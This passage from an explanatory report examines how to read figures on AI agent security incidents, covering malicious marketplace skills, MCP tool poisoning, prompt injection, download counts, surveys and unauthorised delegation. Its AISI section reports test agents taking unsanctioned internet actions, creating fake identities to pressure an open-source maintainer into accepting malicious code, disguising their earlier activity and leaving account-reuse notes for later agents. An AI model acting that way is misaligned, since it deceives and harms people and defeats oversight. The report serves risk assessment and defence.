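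If the pump maker installed 20 skills at random from a marketplace where one in 300 is malicious, it would have a 6% chance of installing at least one malicious skill. At Koi's original figure of 12%, the chance would be 92%. Both estimates assume random selection, so they don't apply to a company that picks well-known skills and checks the publisher, or to one whose staff search for a popular name and install a copy with a misspelt title. Koi found 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own installation tool.

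### Flagged, vulnerable and malicious tools

Figures for MCP servers are even easier to misread. The security vendor OX Security analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, skills and ordinary npm and PyPI packages. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of flagged MCP servers. That percentage excludes servers that were not flagged, so it is not the rate among all MCP servers.

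Infosecurity Magazine does not give the number of MCP servers OX flagged, so its figures are not enough to calculate what share of all servers the 22% represents. If OX had examined 20,000 servers and flagged 400, 22% of those would be 88 servers, or 0.44% of the total. If it had flagged 4,000, the same 22% would be 880 servers, or 4.4%.

The same article says that 82% were malicious in the first version OX observed. This must be 82% of the servers OX had already judged malicious, since otherwise more than four in five MCP servers would be malicious. The figure is still useful to defenders because a check that compares each new version with the previous one will not catch a tool that was malicious from the start.

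A percentage from Glow Labs, the research team of another security vendor, has the same problem. Glow Labs studied sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested MCP servers that their developers had abandoned. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) notes that the research looked only at sessions with an abandoned server. The 98% therefore does not show how often agents choose such servers.

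Other studies count weaknesses or abilities. Noma Security examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight risky abilities, such as running arbitrary code or changing data. Help Net Security reports that most of the widely used skills had at least one. The purchasing agent's order connector would count as risky by this standard, because placing an order changes data. An attacker could misuse that ability, but the connector needs it to do its job.

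Automated searches for weaknesses also produce many false findings. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to look for vulnerabilities in more than 19,000 open-source MCP repositories. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable. Counting every unverified finding as a real weakness would overstate the problem by a factor of about 24.

Actual attacks may be rarer still. A scan by northecho-dev flagged 7 of 1,139 MCP servers for possible malicious instructions in their tool descriptions, and manual checks confirmed none of them. If the test were perfect and the sample random, the formula used for the 300 models would give an upper bound of 0.26% on the share of servers with such instructions. If the scan caught only one attack in five, the bound would be 1.3%.

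The sample was not random, however. The scan started with 1,595 servers from public lists and registries, and more than a quarter dropped out because the program could not download or read them. The result does not apply to hosted services such as the pump maker's freight-rate service.

### From downloads to victims

Large download figures often serve as a proxy for the number of victims. Zenity Labs found that attackers had copied skills on a registry called skills.sh, waited for the copies to become popular and then added instructions to steal credentials. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. As TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes, these installs did not represent unique users, and Zenity could not say how many people the attack had affected.

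One developer can install a skill on several machines, and automated systems may install it again for every job. Many of the installs probably also happened while the skills were still harmless. Noma observes that skills are usually static files that someone has to update by hand, so some early users may never have received the malicious version.

SC Media similarly says that the first wave of the May and June worms hit more than 170 packages "representing over 518 million downloads". The download figure indicates how popular the packages were, not how many people installed a malicious version. The worms' victims included OpenAI, but the number of companies hit cannot be estimated from the download total.

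The abandoned MCP servers in the Glow study have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. One of them has a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the user's computer through a prompt injection. Help Net Security reports that nobody had yet seen an attacker use it. There can therefore be millions of downloads and no known victims, though some victims may not have noticed.

### AISI's 122 test runs

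In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times in a simulated network, using agents built on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions by the agents on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI's investigation found no real-world harm. The incident count is therefore 19 if it includes every attempt, but zero if it includes only those that caused harm.

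The 19 actions are a poor basis for a rate because one agent can take many in a single run, so the share of runs is a better measure. Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) had at least one, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5% to 14.4% (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result if every run were independent). This is an average across models, and the rates for individual models differ widely.

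| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall 8% depends on how many runs each model received. Without Mythos 5, it would have been 1 in 79, or 1.3%. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub that explained how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity.

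The conditions also differed greatly from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The agents' task was to break into something, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks encourage such behaviour, though some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

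There is no known factor for converting a rate under these conditions into one for a purchasing agent with its filters on. The rate also depends heavily on the setting and on what counts as an incident. In its July review, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, about one in 47,000, compared with one run in 12 at AISI. These two rates are not comparable, because Anthropic was looking for break-ins at real organisations, while AISI also counted failed attempts.

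The tests are still useful to the pump maker because its agent may also receive a task it cannot complete within the rules, such as finding 2,000 bearings by tomorrow when no approved supplier has them. The company can tell the agent to return such tasks to a buyer, and can watch for unusual actions in case the agent does not. These precautions are sensible whether the true rate is one in 100 or one in a million.

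### Votes and surveys

OWASP's list can be used to compare what security practitioners fear with what public records contain. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. They ranked misinformation, meaning false output that people or other software act on, near the bottom, although it was near the top of the incident record.

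OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to companies' efforts at defence, which stop many attacks from becoming recorded incidents. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely used prompt injection, if victims did not notice it, or if they recorded the result as a data leak. The incidents came from vulnerability databases, which mainly collect faults in products and may miss attacks on individual companies. OWASP would need figures on blocked attempts to choose between these explanations.

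A survey of companies could find incidents that never become public, but its result would depend heavily on how the question is worded. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 companies, of which 50 had a real agent incident in the past year and 40 of those noticed it. Of the other 950, one in five (190) suspects an incident because an agent did something odd. If the question covers "confirmed or suspected" incidents, 230 companies will answer yes, giving a reported rate of 23%. The true rate is 5%, and only 40 of the 230 positive answers refer to a real incident.

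The choice of companies can distort the result even when the question is precise. Suppose 40% of companies with an incident reply to the survey, but only 20% of the others do, perhaps because the subject interests them less. Then 20 of the 50 affected companies reply and 190 of the 950 unaffected ones, so the reported rate is 9.5%, almost twice the true rate of 5%. A security vendor that surveys its own customers also has an unrepresentative sample, because those customers have tools for noticing problems and may run more agents than the average company.

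Surveys can still be useful. A good one would draw companies at random, ask separately about confirmed and suspected incidents, and ask what evidence supported each confirmed incident. It would also record how many agents each company runs, since companies with more agents have more opportunities for an incident. If the survey's sponsor sells protection against these incidents, readers should at least expect it to publish the questions and the response rate.

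### Unauthorised delegation

Unauthorised delegation may be the hardest of these incidents to count, because the logs may record the quotation agent's actions as the buyer's, nothing fails, and no security program raises an alarm.

OWASP's category of "excessive agency" comes closest to measuring unauthorised delegation. It covers agents with more functions, permissions or independence than they need, and it rose from sixth to third place in the 2026 list. Invicti says that the vote and the incident data agree especially clearly on this rise. But the category cannot be used to count unauthorised delegations, because it also includes cases where a single agent with overly broad permissions deletes files without involving another agent.

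The incidents at OpenAI and AISI show that agents sometimes pass on accounts and tasks without permission. Both happened during security tests, and the details are known because investigators could examine the agents' records. To estimate how often this happens in ordinary business, companies would have to log every handover and the permission the principal had given, then check a random sample.

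### The evidence for each kind of incident

| Kind of incident | Best available figure | What the figure measures | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from deliberately backdoored weights or training data | No case in OWASP's summaries for the first three quarters of 2026 | Selected public incidents | Weak, because few victims could recognise a case |
| Malicious skills | 0.3% to 17% | Share of the skills examined | Strong that they exist; the share depends on date, marketplace and definition |
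| Malicious instructions in MCP tool descriptions | None confirmed in 1,139 servers | Open-source servers that one program could read | Weak, from a single unreviewed scan |
| Compromised ordinary packages | More than 170 in the first wave of the May and June worms | Packages affected | Strong for the number of packages; the number of victims is unknown |
| Prompt injection | Outside the top ten by incident count | Incidents in public vulnerability databases | Strong that it works; its frequency is unknown |
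| Unsanctioned actions by agents | 10 of 122 runs | Hacking tests with safeguards off | Good for those tests; almost no bearing on ordinary use |
| Unauthorised delegation | No rate | Individual incidents and demonstrations | Strong that it happens; its frequency is unknown |
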